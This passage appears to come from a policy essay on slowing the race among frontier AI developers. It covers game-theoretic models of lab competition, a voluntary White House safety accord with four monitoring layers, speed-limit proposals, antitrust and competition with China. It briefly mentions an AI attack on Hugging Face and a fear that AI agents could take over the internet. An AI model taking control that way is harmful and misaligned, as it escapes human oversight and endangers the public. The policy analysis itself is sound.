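This design puts more checks inside the project but weakens those outside it. Other countries might restrain an American project by refusing to supply chipmaking parts, but a coalition that included the whole supply chain would be much harder to threaten. Outsiders would then depend on the coalition's promises, which no court could enforce.

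### When only one developer slows down

Gan finds that it would help only a little if one developer tried to slow the race by setting an example, as an alternative to a merger. The table starts from a race in which three labs each spend 50% of their computing power on capability and the risk of catastrophe is 75%.

| Share spent on capability by the lab that slows down | Share its two rivals then choose | Risk if one lab slows down | Risk if a rule binds all three |
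|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, one lab almost stops capability research but reduces risk only 27% as much as a common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from removing the lab's own third of the industry's hazard. If its rivals had kept their plans unchanged, the formulas would give a risk of about 61%.

When one lab shows restraint, its rivals' chances of winning rise towards 50%, where a head start improves the odds most, so they have more reason to hurry. But they also have more to lose in a catastrophe. With three labs, this second effect is stronger only if the prize for the market leader is more than three times what each lab would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, a slight slowdown by one lab makes the others speed up.

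A voluntary promise by all three labs to slow down wouldn't hold in the model either, because at the pace they would choose together, each would gain by speeding up again, especially in secret.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, presents a more encouraging model. According to UChicago Harris, they find that if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every company better off. But companies have trouble making such commitments convincing, especially since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

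Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also see merit in a publicly funded developer that puts safety before speed, because it would offer a safer route to AGI and could encourage private companies to be more cautious. UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea. A public developer needn't satisfy investors, so it might find it easier to keep to a slow pace. But the Soviet reactor programme had no investors either, and it still put production targets ahead of safety.

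Their other recommendation would concentrate power. They favour limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, so that each can afford both safety and new capabilities. This recommendation comes from a model in which every company suffers the catastrophe, so it offers little evidence about how a few well-funded companies would treat the public.

### Publishing every discovery

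Open publication could slow the race without a merger or a speed limit. Gan considers an ideal case in which every lab immediately publishes what it learns about improving AI. The labs then all work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead, and going faster no longer helps a lab win the prize. Each lab's research also makes every lab's systems more dangerous, including its own, so each lab takes the whole increase in danger into account. In the model, the labs slow down to the pace they would choose under a common rule.

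Gan gives three reasons why real publication would work less well:

- Companies publish late. A lab that kept each discovery to itself for three months would have a three-month head start, which in the model improves its odds against a rival by about 25%.
- Some research would stay private, and companies could still race with that.
- Foreign rivals could read the published findings.

Another problem is misuse, which the model doesn't cover. If a lab published everything it knew about making models better at hacking, criminals could use it too. The labs in the model slow down only because they fear a catastrophe that would destroy them all, so a company that thought the danger was slight would have no reason to slow down once its discoveries were public.

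### The White House accord

The government's main response in 2026 was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, executives from five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. As Mascellino explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it calls for four layers of control:

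1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties and mentions only that laws may make sense later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described the accord as only "a start", Axios reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

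The four layers address some of what went wrong before the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI ran dangerous tests without monitoring them and its leaders didn't hear about the warning signs. But the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so, as Gan points out, each lab would gain as much from speeding up as before. Better safety work would lower the risk, but the labs would use part of the improvement to go faster.

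The accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so customers and voters may learn little from them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Proposals to limit speed

In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, arguing that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They did not say when those tools should be used.

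Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers do learn a lot from current models, and he believed that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He was alarmed by how much AI was speeding up its own development and by the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

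Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access employees have, as banks sometimes do for their supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Leaders of other large AI companies soon backed the call for a slowdown, as Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026).

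Any limit needs something that an inspector can measure. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four possibilities:

| Rule | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | It is only a stopgap |
| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | It gains most of its time early, when the danger is lower |
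| Older models for AI research | Companies do research only with models that are at least nine months old | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| A maximum level of risk | Assessors allow no more than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe a month | Estimates are subjective and companies will try to influence them |

The second rule uses publication in much the same way as Gan's model does. Auditors can't easily tell safety research from capability research, so the company has to publish most of the work it counts as safety. If it secretly used the computing power for that work to improve its models, it would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

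The AI Futures Project considers a risk limit the best option if a government can run it well, because companies could then go faster whenever they found a safer method. But its example limit allows a very high risk. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows no more than a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, even though an aircraft accident doesn't threaten humanity.

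Amodei's proposal for a law resembles the third rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called for risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and a way to control the pace of the frontier as a whole. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Two weeks gives evaluators little time to study a new model, but each extra day puts a company at a greater disadvantage if its competitors don't wait. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

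Some members of Congress have started to turn these ideas into law. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, deals directly with speed. It would let a regulator make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to build them. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is as long as the whole full-speed takeoff in Gan's main example.

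On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested limiting capability instead. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before going beyond each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words.

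Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Limiting it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at a task such as hacking without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic now agree publicly that a limit could be useful, but they don't yet agree on what to measure.

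### Would antitrust law allow it?

Companies that jointly agree to hold back better products may be acting as a cartel. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Lawyers have warned even about the accord, because it commits direct competitors to regular meetings about standards.

The simplest solution is for the government to impose the limit, since a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. Voluntary standards also have some protection. Gan notes that US Justice Department guidance calls for weighing the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition.

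A speed limit also differs from an ordinary cartel, which raises prices by selling less. A company that uses less computing power for research has more for serving customers, and the AI Futures Project's 70% minimum would require the company to use most of its computing power that way. But customers would wait longer for better models. Gan doesn't claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

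The White House has shown little interest in breaking up the industry. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, a senior economic official, as saying that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now". He pointed to at least five frontier labs that keep overtaking each other. His argument for leaving companies alone depends on their competing, so it offers little reassurance to companies that want permission to compete less.

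Antitrust law would be at least as much of an obstacle to a merger. Hadshar and Davidson cite it as one reason a single Western project isn't inevitable.

### Who would the rules favour?

Some critics think the leading companies want regulation because it would protect them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry would shape the rules to suit itself, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

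In the Bueno de Mesquita model, companies in a race may have a different selfish motive for supporting common rules. Each would prefer to go more slowly but can't risk doing so alone. A company's self-interest is therefore weak evidence that a rule is bad for the public. The rule's details are better evidence, particularly whether it restricts the company that proposed it and who decides when somebody has broken it.

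The accord that Sacks praised is open to the same suspicion. He said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, but they can break their promises without legal penalty. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that in August the government also agreed a voluntary framework with the largest AI companies and kept it private, which upset smaller developers.

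Small developers have good reason to worry about the cost of rules. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. Amodei would exempt companies that aren't at the frontier. According to Lawfare, he has repeatedly argued for lighter requirements on smaller companies, and his plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover only models above a computing-power threshold.

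An exemption protects small companies only while they stay small. A challenger would have to pay for audits as soon as it tried to reach the frontier, which is also when it would start to threaten the leaders. A common speed limit could also protect the leaders. In Gan's model, labs that all slow down equally keep the same chances of winning, so a company already ahead would stay ahead. Making the leader share or sell older models, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest, would partly offset this.

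The government could also abuse a rule to favour its friends. Amodei would let it block models only over four risks, including loss of control and biological weapons, and would add protections against political favouritism. The AI Futures Project thinks a minimum share of computing power would be harder to abuse, because every frontier company would have to meet the same number. A risk limit could match the real danger best, but it would also give a hostile government the most power over developers, because officials who disliked a company could pressure the assessors to find its models too dangerous.

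### Would foreign rivals catch up?

A domestic limit on the pace of AI development doesn't bind China, whose best models are only a few months behind. Merging American developers into a single project has the same problem, because that project would also lose its lead if it slowed down and China didn't.

The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models. Those models would be weaker, and there would be less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible while Chinese developers mostly follow American ones, but it would matter less once they were close enough to make progress on their own. Amodei would also keep the export controls that limit China's supply of chips while seeking an agreement on safety, though he accepts that it would be difficult to check whether an authoritarian state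 was keeping to a limit. The American and Chinese governments have begun to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

If a foreign rival left the United States time for only a short delay, a common rule would reduce the risk much less. Gan calculates that the best rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months would lower the risk from 75% to 47%, compared with 6% when longer delays are possible. That is still a larger reduction than one lab could achieve by almost stopping its own capability research.

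The AI Futures Project would let the government tighten its risk limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. American companies would then have the most freedom to take risks when the race was closest.
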